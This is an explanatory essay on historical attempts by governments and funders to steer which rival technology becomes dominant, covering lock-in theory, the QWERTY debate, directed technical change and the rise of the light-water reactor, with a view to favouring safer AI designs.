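# Historical precedents for deliberately steering which technological paradigm wins

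## What counts as steering a technology

Steering a technology means trying to change which of several rival technical solutions becomes the usual one. Governments do most of it, though research agencies and private funders do it too. The cases people cite as successes or failures involve nuclear reactors, solar cells, batteries and electric vehicles, mobile phones, computer networks, light bulbs, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and research on artificial intelligence (AI). They are relevant to the current question of whether a government or funder could favour some kinds of AI system over others, for example because those kinds look safer.

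A government may spend heavily on a technology that would have won anyway. Its spending may also decide which technology wins, even though nobody intended that particular version to win. Judging whether a case counts as steering therefore requires defined terms and an explicit test.

### Paradigms, designs and dominant designs

The word "paradigm" entered the economics of innovation with Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, by analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. A technological paradigm is a shared basic approach to a technical problem, within which many particular designs are possible. The internal combustion engine is one and the semiconductor is another; in AI, symbolic reasoning and deep learning are two. (Some writers use the word for whole eras of the economy, such as that of electricity. Dosi's sense is narrower.)

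*Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) describes three ingredients of a paradigm. The first is a body of knowledge, part of it tacit, meaning that practitioners cannot fully write it down. The second is a set of shared ideas about how to do things and how to improve them. The third is usually a basic model of the product, which engineers refine for years. In aircraft, for instance, wing loading, take-off weight, speed and range have changed in a fairly regular way as engineers refined the basic model.

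Dosi and Nelson (2010), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, add that a paradigm includes criteria for assessing performance. This makes it hard to compare paradigms fairly, since the criteria in common use are likely to be those on which the dominant paradigm does well.

A design is a particular technical solution within a paradigm, such as the light-water reactor or the crystalline silicon solar cell. In AI, it is usually called an architecture. A design becomes the dominant design when it takes most of a market or research field and newcomers copy it by default. Under Henderson and Clark's 1990 definition, reproduced on the web page *Dominant design*, a dominant design contains basic choices "that are not revisited in every subsequent design".

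Not every paradigm produces a dominant design. Dosi and Nelson's example is pharmaceuticals, where firms share knowledge and search methods, yet two molecules aimed at the same disease may have very different structures. A government that backs one molecule has picked a product without setting a pattern that the rest of the industry will copy.

Cimoli and Dosi doubt that price changes alone can redirect a paradigm very far. They argue that learning is local and cumulative, so firms look for improvements close to the techniques they already use, and even a large change in relative prices leaves the search within fairly narrow paths. However, they think persistent shocks to prices or demand are likely to have irreversible effects on which paradigm spreads, provided that an alternative exists. Institutions also have some influence. But STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological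 trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's 1982 article, points out that Dosi offers no model for predicting or engineering a specific paradigm.

### Three levels of contest

Solar power and coal compete as categories of technology. Within solar power, crystalline silicon cells compete with a different design, thin film, which has a very thin light-absorbing layer on glass or another backing. Crystalline silicon cells also come in competing variants, some cut from a single crystal and others from a block of many crystals.

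A policy can favour one technology over another without favouring any particular design within it. For example, a subsidy for every unit of solar electricity favours solar over coal, but it is technology-neutral between silicon and thin film, meaning that it specifies a result and leaves the design open. If silicon then drives out thin film, policymakers can claim some credit for the advance of solar power, but they would need further evidence to claim that they chose silicon.

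People often blur these levels when they cite precedents. If a government helped a whole category grow, that is weak evidence that it could have picked the winner within the category, because picking a winner takes much more technical knowledge and has different opponents. Someone who hopes to favour one AI architecture over another needs precedents about designs, or about paradigms if the aim is to displace deep learning altogether.

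### Four conditions

A government or funder deliberately steered a design to victory if the case meets four conditions:

1. Intent: someone intended that design to win.
2. Strength: they used an instrument strong enough to matter.
3. Counterfactual: the outcome differs from what would probably have happened without the action.
4. Persistence: the outcome lasted after the support ended.

Intent is easy to assume in hindsight. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, sum up the logic of industrial policy as "We promote X but not Y", and note that governments typically leave the "not Y" unsaid. The policy instrument doesn't reveal the purpose either, since a tariff may protect a young industry, raise revenue or please a lobby. One has to look at what officials wrote at the time. In earlier work, Juhász and others did this on a large scale by training language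 models to sort official measures by the aims in their descriptions. The aim also has to concern the right level, since a minister who wants nuclear power may not care which type of reactor supplies it.

Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, treat political decision-making as a third force of selection, alongside the market and the technology itself. In their model, the interaction of the three can lead one technology to prevail without any particular actor having chosen it.

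The strength of steering is relative to the contest between technologies, and measuring it requires adding up different policies. China's plan for 2006 to 2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, and the support that followed included subsidies for production, investment and the entry of new firms. In 2009 the government shifted from encouraging entry to consolidating the industry, and from 2013 it periodically reviewed which firms deserved priority. Juhász and colleagues use the case to show why simply counting policies is misleading, because a subsidy to one firm and the reorganisation of a whole sector can each count as one.

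Strong steering does not make a bad design work, either, even when it comes from a king. Dosi and Nelson give the example of the Vasa, a 17th-century Swedish warship that sank almost immediately because the king had intervened in its design.

The counterfactual is the hardest condition to establish, because governments do not choose at random what to support. Juhász and colleagues set out the problem in a small model. Without any policy, an industry's performance is (1 − θ)A, where A stands for something like productivity and θ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the market failure holding the industry back. A subsidy s, also between 0 and 1, changes performance to

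(1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

The last term is the cost of intervening. It rises more and more steeply with the subsidy, and φ is larger where the government is less capable. At the best subsidy, the gain from slightly increasing it, θA, equals the extra cost, φα′(s). So a well-meaning government gives most to the industries with the largest θ, which are also the weakest to begin with. If industries differ only in θ, those with the highest subsidies will perform worst, even though every subsidy helped. A government that merely rewards its friends can produce the same pattern, so one cannot tell the two governments apart from the correlation between support and performance.

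When designs compete, officials may prefer to back one that already looks promising, and the leading firms are often best placed to ask for money. If that design wins, people may credit the programme with a result that would have happened without it. The most useful evidence of whether the programme mattered comes from countries that did not intervene and from how the designs compared just before the intervention began.

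Persistence needs to be a separate condition, as an invented case shows. Suppose delivery firms can choose between two kinds of cooling unit for their vans, A and B. The transport ministry announces that it wants A to become the standard and pays 60% of its price for ten years. A takes 80% of sales, while B has 70% of the market in otherwise similar neighbouring countries that pay no subsidy, so the ministry has clearly affected sales. An evaluator in the ninth year would report a success, but within five years of the subsidy ending, A's share is below 10%. The ministry had a clear intention, a strong instrument and a real effect, but it did not change which technology won.

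Whether a design keeps its lead depends largely on increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive the more people have already used it. If these returns are strong enough, they end in lock-in, where the leader keeps winning because it is ahead. While a mandate or subsidy is still in force, nobody can yet say whether the case meets the persistence condition.

A case can meet all four conditions and still be bad policy. For Juhász and colleagues, who separate effectiveness from success, a policy that boosts investment in steel when the market failures are in pharmaceuticals is effective but inefficient. To show that steering is possible, a policy only needs to be effective. Judging whether the chosen design deserved to win also requires evidence about the losing designs, which is often scarce because few people kept developing them.

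### The instruments

Governments and funders have six main instruments for steering:

- Research funding pays for work on a design, often before the design can earn any money.
- Public purchasing turns the state into a customer, sometimes the first one.
- A deployment subsidy pays people or firms for installing or buying a technology, as opposed to paying for research on it.
- A mandate obliges firms or households to sell or use a technology, while a ban takes a rival off the market.
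- A compulsory standard fixes technical specifications that every product of a given kind must meet.
- The choice of an evaluation test settles how funders and researchers compare designs, and so favours whichever design does best on that test.

The evaluation test is the least obvious of these. The page *Dominant design* describes a technology's evaluation policy as a system of judgements about which factors matter, how to measure them and how to value them, and compares its role to that of an accepted paradigm in science. These judgements are seldom purely technical. A funder that changes the test can change which design looks best without naming one, and perhaps without having one in mind. This makes the instrument easy to use, but it also makes intent hard to prove.

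The instruments differ in how narrowly they can target a technology. A compulsory standard usually has to specify a design or something close to it. Research funding can be narrow or broad, and a deployment subsidy often rewards a result that several designs could deliver. Governments also combine instruments, as China did in shipbuilding, which makes it hard to tell which one produced the result.

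Statistics on industrial policy cover only part of this range. In the data that Juhász and colleagues present for 2010 to 2022, subsidies and export-related measures account for almost 90% of interventions and import tariffs for less than 1.2%. But these figures come from a database of commercial policy, where a research agency's choice of benchmark would hardly appear.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

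Juhász and colleagues observe that both sides in the debate over industrial policy have relied on their favourite examples. Two of the best known are Solyndra and Tesla, which both received loan guarantees from the US Department of Energy. Solyndra, a solar cell maker, failed, while Tesla used its guarantee to avert failure and became a very large company. Critics can cite Solyndra and advocates can cite Tesla, but neither example is much evidence of how the department's lending did as a whole.

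The problem is worse when failures are forgotten. In a hypothetical example, forty programmes each back a single design, and ten of them yield a benefit of 8 while thirty yield nothing. Another forty each spread their money over several designs and yield 2. Both groups average 2, but if historians forget the thirty programmes that failed, the single-design programmes appear to average 8, four times their true average.

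Management research ran into the same problem with companies. The researcher Jerker Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures as well as successes. They replied, "We haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

Successes that people remember attract credit afterwards. *Evaluating Evaluations of Innovation Policy* (Collin, Sandström and Wennberg, 2022) examined 110 evaluations of Swedish innovation policy from 2005 to 2019. Most were positive, about a third were neutral and very few were negative. Consulting firms wrote the majority. Swedish innovation policy may simply have been good, but few of the evaluations used causal methods, so most could not establish whether it was. The evaluations cover only one country and are not a history of technology, but a historian who relies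 on such reports will repeat their optimistic conclusions.

Fame also shapes the choice of precedents for AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer says he chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how they were governed. This is a sensible way to choose cases for checking arguments already in circulation, but it can't show how often a kind of policy works.

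Juhász and colleagues find that recent studies with careful research designs are on the whole more favourable to industrial policy than older correlational work, and that the policies typically shifted resources in the intended direction. Most of these recent studies cover industries and regions, and fewer cover contests between technical designs.

A better sample would include everything that one funder backed. In Chile, four projects supported by Fundación Chile, salmon farming above all, reportedly covered the costs of all its other ventures, so how well the funder appears to have done depends on which project one picks. Comparable lists for rival technical designs are rare, and writers on technology return to the cases that attracted attention. Those cases include failures, such as the Fifth Generation project. The programmes most likely to be missing are the modest ones that backed a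 design, changed nothing and closed quietly, and nobody knows how many there were.

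## Lock-in, and when a temporary push can change the winner

In the invented cooling-unit example, the subsidy's effect did not last because A had no increasing returns to adoption. Many technologies do have them. As adoption grows, engineers find and fix faults, mechanics learn the repairs, and suppliers make cheaper parts. Users may also gain directly from one another's choices. For instance, a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if more connecting railways use it, according to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history. For such technologies, a subsidy or a large order can still matter long after it has ended.

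The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. The article has over 13,000 citations, according to Scott Page's commentary *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*. Before it, economists mostly assumed that the best technology would win in the market. Arthur showed that this depends on whether returns increase with adoption.

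### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must immediately choose A or B and keep it. Each adopter is equally likely to have a natural preference for A or for B, regardless of who came before. Everyone chooses whichever option is worth more to them at that moment.

Let nA and nB be the numbers who have already chosen each technology. For an adopter who prefers A, the payoffs are

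a + r·nA from choosing A, and b + r·nB from choosing B.

Here a is larger than b, and r is the bonus that each earlier adopter adds. This adopter will nevertheless choose B if b + r·nB is larger than a + r·nA, which happens when

nB − nA > (a − b)/r.

The barrier is therefore the preference gap divided by the bonus. If the gap is 2 and the bonus is 0.1, the barrier is a lead of 20. Once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B. (At exactly 20 they are indifferent.) For simplicity, suppose people who prefer B have the same gap and bonus, so A's barrier is also a lead of 20. Arthur lets both numbers differ between the two types.

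While the lead stays between the barriers, it follows a random walk, with each new arrival moving it up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually it crosses a barrier, and from then on every arrival chooses the leader. The technologies start with equal chances, but if B gets 10 ahead, A's chance of winning falls to about 25%. The order in which a few dozen people arrive can therefore permanently decide which technology wins, and someone who knew everyone's preferences but not that order could not have predicted the winner.

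Without increasing returns, the same random arrivals have no lasting effect. If the bonus is zero, everyone follows their own preference and the shares settle near one half. If wider use makes a technology less attractive, adopters move towards whichever one is behind. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes less attractive as good dam sites run out. He expected most ways of generating electricity to face diminishing returns eventually and so to share the market. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience level off before either is far enough ahead to lock out the other.

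### The cost of reopening a contest

Suppose B has locked in and A's backers want to reverse this by subsidising adopters. When B leads by 50, the lead is worth 5 to each new adopter (50 × 0.1). An adopter whose preference for A is worth 2 needs a payment of 3 to choose A, and one whose preference for B is worth 2 needs 7. Half of new adopters are of each type, so the average payment is 5, or 0.1 times the lead.

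Every subsidised adopter shortens the lead by one, so the next costs slightly less. Paying everyone until the lead drops below 20 costs on average

0.1 × (50 + 49 + … + 20), or about 108 units.

If the backers wait until B leads by 100, the same sum starts at 100 and comes to about 486. Doubling the lead multiplies the cost by about four and a half, because the backers must pay more adopters and pay each one more.

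This spending reopens the contest, but B is still 19 adopters ahead when the payments stop. People who prefer A now choose it without a subsidy, but B needs only one or two more net adopters to lock in again, while A needs about forty. A wins only about 2.5% to 5% of the time, depending on what indifferent adopters do. A government that stopped paying at the first sign of unsubsidised demand would usually lose everything it had spent.

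Continuing would be fairly cheap, because only the adopters who prefer B still need paying. Erasing B's lead costs another 28.5 units on average and gives A an even chance. Another 10.5 units takes A to its own barrier. Making A certain to win in this model therefore costs about 147 units when B starts 50 ahead and 525 when B starts 100 ahead. If the backers had acted while the technologies were level, 10.5 units would have been enough.

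All these sums assume that the government can tell the two types apart. If it has to offer everyone what a person who prefers B would demand, reopening the contest from a lead of 50 costs about 170 units instead of 108.

Arthur concluded that subsidising a technology that has fallen behind puts policy on a "razor-edge", because small subsidies fail to re-establish it and large ones drive out the former leader. This is a problem for a government that wants to keep both in use, as with road and rail freight. If the government has a clear favourite, he recommended tilting adoption towards it at the outset. He also considered giving early adopters a right to compensation from later ones, like a patent. But latecomers could easily get round a narrow right, and a broad one, such as one covering all steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring the field.

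A tax or subsidy that is correct by the usual economic standard may be the wrong size to change which technology wins. The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage done. In a CESifo working paper on green technology with increasing returns, Dhami and a co-author find that this tax can conflict with getting firms to adopt the clean technology, and they work out how subsidies should vary over time.

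### Why a planner can also back the wrong design

Acting early takes a smaller push, but nobody knows much about the designs then. A central authority that considers everyone's interests might choose better than Arthur's adopters, who care only about their own payoffs. Robin Cowan examined this possibility in a doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (1987), in which a planner decides which technology to use in every period.

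In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) treats the choice between technologies as a multi-armed bandit problem. A slot machine has several arms that pay out with different probabilities, and the player pulls one at a time to maximise the expected present value of all the winnings. Testing the other arms gives up money, but a player who always pulls the arm that looks best learns nothing about them.

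In a hypothetical example, design B is known to succeed in 60% of trials. The planner thinks design A is equally likely to be good, with a success rate of 80%, or bad, with a rate of 40%. A is in fact good, but the planner tries it twice and both trials fail. This would happen 4% of the time with a good design and 36% of the time with a bad one, so the planner should now put the probability that A is good at only 10% and expect a success rate of 44%. If each trial counts for 10% less than the one before, the expected benefit of testing A further is smaller than the expected loss from not using B. The planner therefore switches to B and gives up the better design, even though switching was the right decision given the evidence.

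In Cowan's model, a planner repeatedly chooses between two technologies whose merits are uncertain. Without increasing returns, the planner can never rule out going back to the other technology, because the current favourite may disappoint. With increasing returns, each use also improves the technology being used, so the planner eventually settles on one technology for good, and it may be the inferior one. Simulations supported the further conjectures that stronger learning makes lock-in happen sooner and makes an inferior winner more likely.

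In Cowan's model, central control beats the free market on average, but the result of a single programme, good or bad, doesn't prove whether its planner chose well. His case study was the light-water reactor. The model also supports testing several designs more than once before any of them goes into wide use, since a second or third trial sacrifices least while no rival has accumulated much experience.

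### QWERTY and the case against lock-in

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to a machine that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied to patent in 1867. Its typebars jammed if struck in quick succession, and the typist could not see the result without lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics brought the layout close to today's.

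At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other makers soon had mechanisms that didn't jam in this way. Some offered the "Ideal" keyboard, which had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. As more typists were trained, using QWERTY became cheaper relative to other layouts. Because retraining a typist was expensive and changing a keyboard's design was cheap, manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David called these three features, in order, technical interrelatedness, economies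 of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment.

David argued that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard, and his example of a better one was the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. The Navy reported a rise in output of about 74%, according to the Library of Congress (2023), which also notes that Dvorak was by then a Navy commander working on efficiency. In 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government and was a large enough buyer to push another keyboard, announced its own experiment. A few months later it decided to keep QWERTY.

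The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected David's account. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reviewed typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. A later paper, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), reports ergonomic estimates that Dvorak is 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, but also finds that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873.

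Whether it is worth switching to Dvorak depends heavily on how much faster it is. Suppose retraining takes 100 hours. If Dvorak is 40% faster, a typist recovers that time after doing work that would have taken 350 hours on QWERTY. If it is 5% faster, recovering the time takes about 2,100 hours' worth of QWERTY work, and someone who types only occasionally would be right not to switch.

In a second article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis separated three claims that people tend to run together when they say that history matters:

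- First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Two formats may be equally good, and one of them has to win.
- Second-degree path dependence means that the choice looks like a mistake afterwards, although nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people knew, or could have found out, that another path was better, and that some feasible arrangement would have put them on it.

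Only the third degree is an error that anyone could have corrected, and they found no convincing case of it. The failure of Cowan's planner after an unlucky run is second-degree.

Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory, using a table of payoffs from Arthur's 1989 article. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster with use and overtakes A's after about thirty adoptions. If each adopter considers only the next payoff, everyone chooses A. They argued that the outcome depends on what adopters know. If the payoffs depend on the final number of users and everybody knows the table, they will expect B to win and choose it from the start. If nobody knows the later payoffs, choosing A is unfortunate, but not a mistake anyone could have prevented. A preventable lock-in requires somebody who knows that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge.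 The owner of B, for example, could profit by paying the first users to adopt it and recovering the money from later ones.

Liebowitz and Margolis use the contest between two home video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS, as an example. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA introduced VHS machines in the United States that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax there within months, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. Arthur had used this contest as an example of increasing returns magnifying luck. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Betamax lost to a product that buyers preferred despite a lead of about two years, and that technical reviewers found no consistent difference in picture quality.

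This is good evidence that a short lead need not be decisive. The general argument is weaker, because an owner can recover early losses only if it controls the technology well enough to charge later users, and nobody owned the combination of keyboards, typing schools and trained typists. Arthur also found that foresight can make lock-in worse when people form rational expectations about what others will choose. Liebowitz and Margolis include the work of organising a switch in its cost, so if persuading millions of users to move together is too expensive, staying put is not an error by their definition.

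Laboratory evidence hasn't settled the matter. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found in a 2009 experiment that participants never stayed with an inferior product, and concluded that the danger of lock-in lies mostly "in the minds of theorists", as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) relates. Bozzo (2009) replied that their design did not really contain increasing returns in David's sense, so participants had no reason to get stuck.

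The dispute matters less for steering than it may seem, because a government can change the winner even when there is no remediable error. In a case of first-degree path dependence, where either design would have served equally well, an early push could decide the outcome without leaving anyone much worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis question the stronger claim that markets often settle on bad designs and that officials could have known better.

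### When the barriers disappear

In Arthur's model, adopters respond to any difference in payoff, however small. *Competing Technologies* (Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2010) simulated adopters who ignore small differences. It began with Arthur's original model, using a preference gap of 0.6 and a bonus of 0.01 per earlier adopter, which puts the barriers at a lead of 60. All ten runs locked in, though not always within the first 10,000 adopters. Halving the bonus moved the barriers out to 120, and many runs did not lock in within 10,000 adopters, because a random walk typically drifts only about 100 steps in that many moves.

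They then assumed that people can't perceive a lead smaller than 5% of the market and follow their own preference instead. Nine out of ten runs no longer locked in, because the barrier is a fixed number of adopters, while 5% of the market rises as the market grows. Once the market reaches 1,200, people notice only a lead of at least 60, and the typical lead by then is about 35. From that point on, adopters overlook leads that would have changed their choice in Arthur's version. The result was similar when people gave up their preferred technology only for a gain of at least 5%.

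If buyers behave like this, a modest temporary subsidy has little lasting effect. A's share rises during the subsidy, then drifts back towards one half. Anyone relying on lock-in should therefore first check that buyers notice and care about the lead. They clearly do with a telephone network or a typing skill, where the wrong choice leaves them stranded, but perhaps much less with a component that nobody sees.

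Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also simulated attempts to undo an existing lock-in. After A had taken two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, they represented a technological breakthrough in B by making both types of adopters' preferences for B ten times as strong and their preferences for A a tenth as strong. This never reversed the lock-in, because when A is 1,000 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 10 to each newcomer, while even the strengthened preference for B is worth only about 8. Forcing a reversal required changing the preferences by another factor of ten.

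Changing the value of the lead worked better in one version of the model. When the bonus from each existing user depended on the technology rather than the type of user, halving A's bonus was enough to turn lock-in to A into lock-in to B. At two-thirds of the market, A has twice as many users as B, so halving what each is worth cancels A's advantage, and B then gains more from every new user. When the bonus depended on the type of user, even thousandfold changes had no effect, and only removing it completely for the people who prefer B restored a balanced market.

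Improving the losing design may therefore achieve less than giving its users a converter or a shared standard that lets them benefit from the leader's network. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff add that politics, the third force in their model, can either break up or reinforce a lock-in that the market and the technology sustain together.

### Redirecting researchers

Policy can steer the people who improve a technology as well as those who buy it. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, producers combine a clean input and a dirty one, and scientists choose to improve whichever input earns them more from an invention.

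Two forces draw them to the more advanced input. It has the larger market, and each improvement builds on a higher level of productivity. A third force works the other way, because the less advanced input is scarcer and fetches a higher price. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily users replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Apart from differences in how hard the research is, and a correction for research in the current period, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

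(Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

Ac and Ad are the productivities of the clean and dirty inputs, and α is the share of machines in production. If ε is below 1, users need both inputs, the exponent is negative and research goes to the less productive one. If ε is above 1, the exponent is positive and research goes to the more productive input, which increases its lead. This produces lock-in as in Arthur's model, but through the choices of scientists rather than adopters.

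It also explains why a temporary subsidy can be enough. If α = 1/3 and ε = 4, the exponent is 2, so when clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns a quarter of what dirty research earns. The government must therefore at least quadruple the reward for clean research. Scientists then switch to it, clean productivity rises and the necessary subsidy shrinks. Once clean technology is as productive as dirty technology, the government can end the subsidy, because clean research now attracts scientists without it. If research raises productivity by 2% a year, catching up takes about 35 years.

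If the government waits 20 years while scientists keep improving the dirty input, clean technology falls to about a third of its rival's productivity. The reward for clean research must then rise ninefold, and catching up takes 55 years. Growth is slow during the catch-up because the economy is improving an input that is still worse than its rival. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a quicker and stronger response shortens this slow phase. With reasonable parameter values and inputs that are close enough substitutes, the best policy redirects research immediately.

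When the clean and dirty inputs are closer substitutes (a higher ε), the exponent is larger, so the same productivity gap requires a larger subsidy at first. But the change lasts after the subsidy ends, and users leave the dirty input as the clean one improves. With weaker substitutes, research may shift to the clean input while use of the dirty one keeps growing, in which case a temporary policy doesn't protect the environment.

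Rival designs for the same job are often closer substitutes than clean and dirty energy as a whole, since most buyers need only one of them. That makes the model encouraging for anyone who wants to steer between designs. But the model assumes that scientists can change fields and that the lagging technology will improve once they work on it, and a funder can't take either for granted.

In a two-country version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer "North" alone may avert an environmental disaster if the inputs are close enough substitutes. The best policy still involves both countries.

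### Evidence from car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Hémous and three co-authors looked for these effects in the car industry. They collected firms' patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean.

Fuel prices, including tax, were the push. Firms face different prices because they sell in different countries, so the economists gave each firm its own average fuel price, weighted by where it had patented in earlier years. They used earlier years so that a firm's later research could not influence its own measure of fuel prices. They could then compare firms in the same year to see whether those exposed to larger price rises changed the direction of their research more.

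A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Firms with a larger stock of clean patents went on to produce more of them, while firms with a history of dirty patents tended to keep producing those. The research of others around them also influenced firms. The theory of directed technical change predicts this pattern, which implies that a push has a delayed benefit, because each clean patent it brings about makes later ones more likely.

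The study is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for a change in which technology wins. It measures inventions, not sales, and fuel taxes in many countries are permanent, so it can't show what would happen after a temporary push ended. It also groups batteries, hybrids and hydrogen fuel cells together as clean technologies. Higher fuel prices made research on all of them more attractive relative to the combustion engine, but that doesn't show which of them would replace it.

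## Selection as a side effect: the light-water reactor

Cowan tested the theory of lock-in on the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. More than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are now of this kind. In the 1950s, several governments were backing other designs, and engineers disagreed about which design would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan attributes the light-water reactor's dominance largely to the US Navy, which had developed it to power submarines.

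### Three ways to build a reactor

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and sustain a chain reaction. In most designs, a material called a moderator first slows the neutrons down. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine.

In a light-water reactor, ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. It is cheap, engineers know it well, and it slows neutrons over a short distance, so the core can be small. But it also absorbs some of the neutrons. To compensate, the fuel has to be enriched, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the form that splits easily, from the natural 0.7% to a few per cent. In one variant, the pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and this water heats a separate loop where steam forms. In the other, the boiling-water reactor, the water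 boils in the core and the steam drives the turbine directly.

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs very few neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. But heavy water is expensive because it makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water. The best-known heavy-water reactor is Canada's CANDU, which holds its fuel in hundreds of separate pressure tubes.

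A gas-graphite reactor uses blocks of graphite as the moderator and a gas, usually carbon dioxide, as the coolant. Early ones ran on natural uranium. Graphite needs more room than water to slow neutrons, and gas carries less heat, so these reactors are very large for the power they produce.

Countries chose reactor fuel partly for political and military reasons. The United States had large enrichment plants left over from its weapons programme, while a country without them could avoid depending on American fuel by using natural uranium. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, points out that operators can refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which suits the production of plutonium for bombs. Light water's rivals therefore had military origins too.

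### From submarines to a power station

A diesel engine needs air, so a submarine of the 1940s could stay submerged only as long as its batteries lasted. After the war the US Navy worked on three solutions: an engine that recycled its own exhaust with stored oxygen, a snorkel that drew in air from the surface, and a nuclear reactor, which needs no air. Captain Hyman Rickover, later an admiral, ran the reactor project.

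Rickover commissioned studies of several coolants but chose light water before the other studies were complete. A submarine's reactor had to be compact, rugged and able to keep working far from any shipyard, but the cost of its power hardly mattered. Liquid sodium carries heat better than water does, but it reacts violently with water, which is a drawback at sea.

The Navy tried both kinds of reactor. *Nautilus*, with a pressurised-water reactor, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955 and performed very well. *Seawolf*, with a sodium-cooled reactor, had leaks in its steam system, and the Navy later replaced the reactor with a light-water one. One boat of each kind is a small trial, and in Cowan's model a planner can abandon a good design after a few bad results. But the Navy was in an arms race and had good reason to choose quickly.

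The design reached the electricity industry by accident. Rickover was developing a larger light-water reactor for an aircraft carrier when the Eisenhower administration moved to cut the project in 1953. As a fallback, he proposed a civilian power station, which would yield knowledge that a future carrier could use. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and the US government wanted to show the world a peaceful use of the atom soon. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that controlled nuclear research and materials, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began producing electricity in December 1957. The AEC paid for and owned its reactor.

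Meanwhile, naval orders were giving a few companies experience that no civilian customer would have paid for. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more. By then, its main reactor suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric (GE), had completed or begun eight power reactors in Europe and the United States. Combustion Engineering, later one of the four American firms to sell commercial reactors, also started working on light-water reactors through a submarine project.

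### Subsidies abroad and fixed prices at home

In 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom, a common organisation for nuclear energy. The six had only one power reactor design of their own, the French gas-graphite reactor, and France hoped Euratom would help spread it. The United States offered Euratom's members subsidies for building reactors, but only for types already tested in the United States, which in practice meant light water. The programme led to three plants, at Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in Germany and Chooz in France, all using American designs. According to Cowan, Europe's interest in light water then encouraged American utilities, and the later rush of American orders encouraged European ones.

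That rush began with a sales campaign. In a turnkey contract, the seller fixes the price before construction starts and bears any unexpected costs. GE sold the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey on these terms in 1963, promising electricity at 4 mills (0.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. This was 60% below the cost the AEC had quoted the year before. Westinghouse soon made similar offers.

*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 turnkey plants. Both companies lost heavily on them. Yet in the year and a half after the offers ended in 1966, utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price. The companies had in effect paid the first users to adopt their technology, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect a technology's owner to do. Cowan notes that this closely resembled the government's subsidies in Europe.

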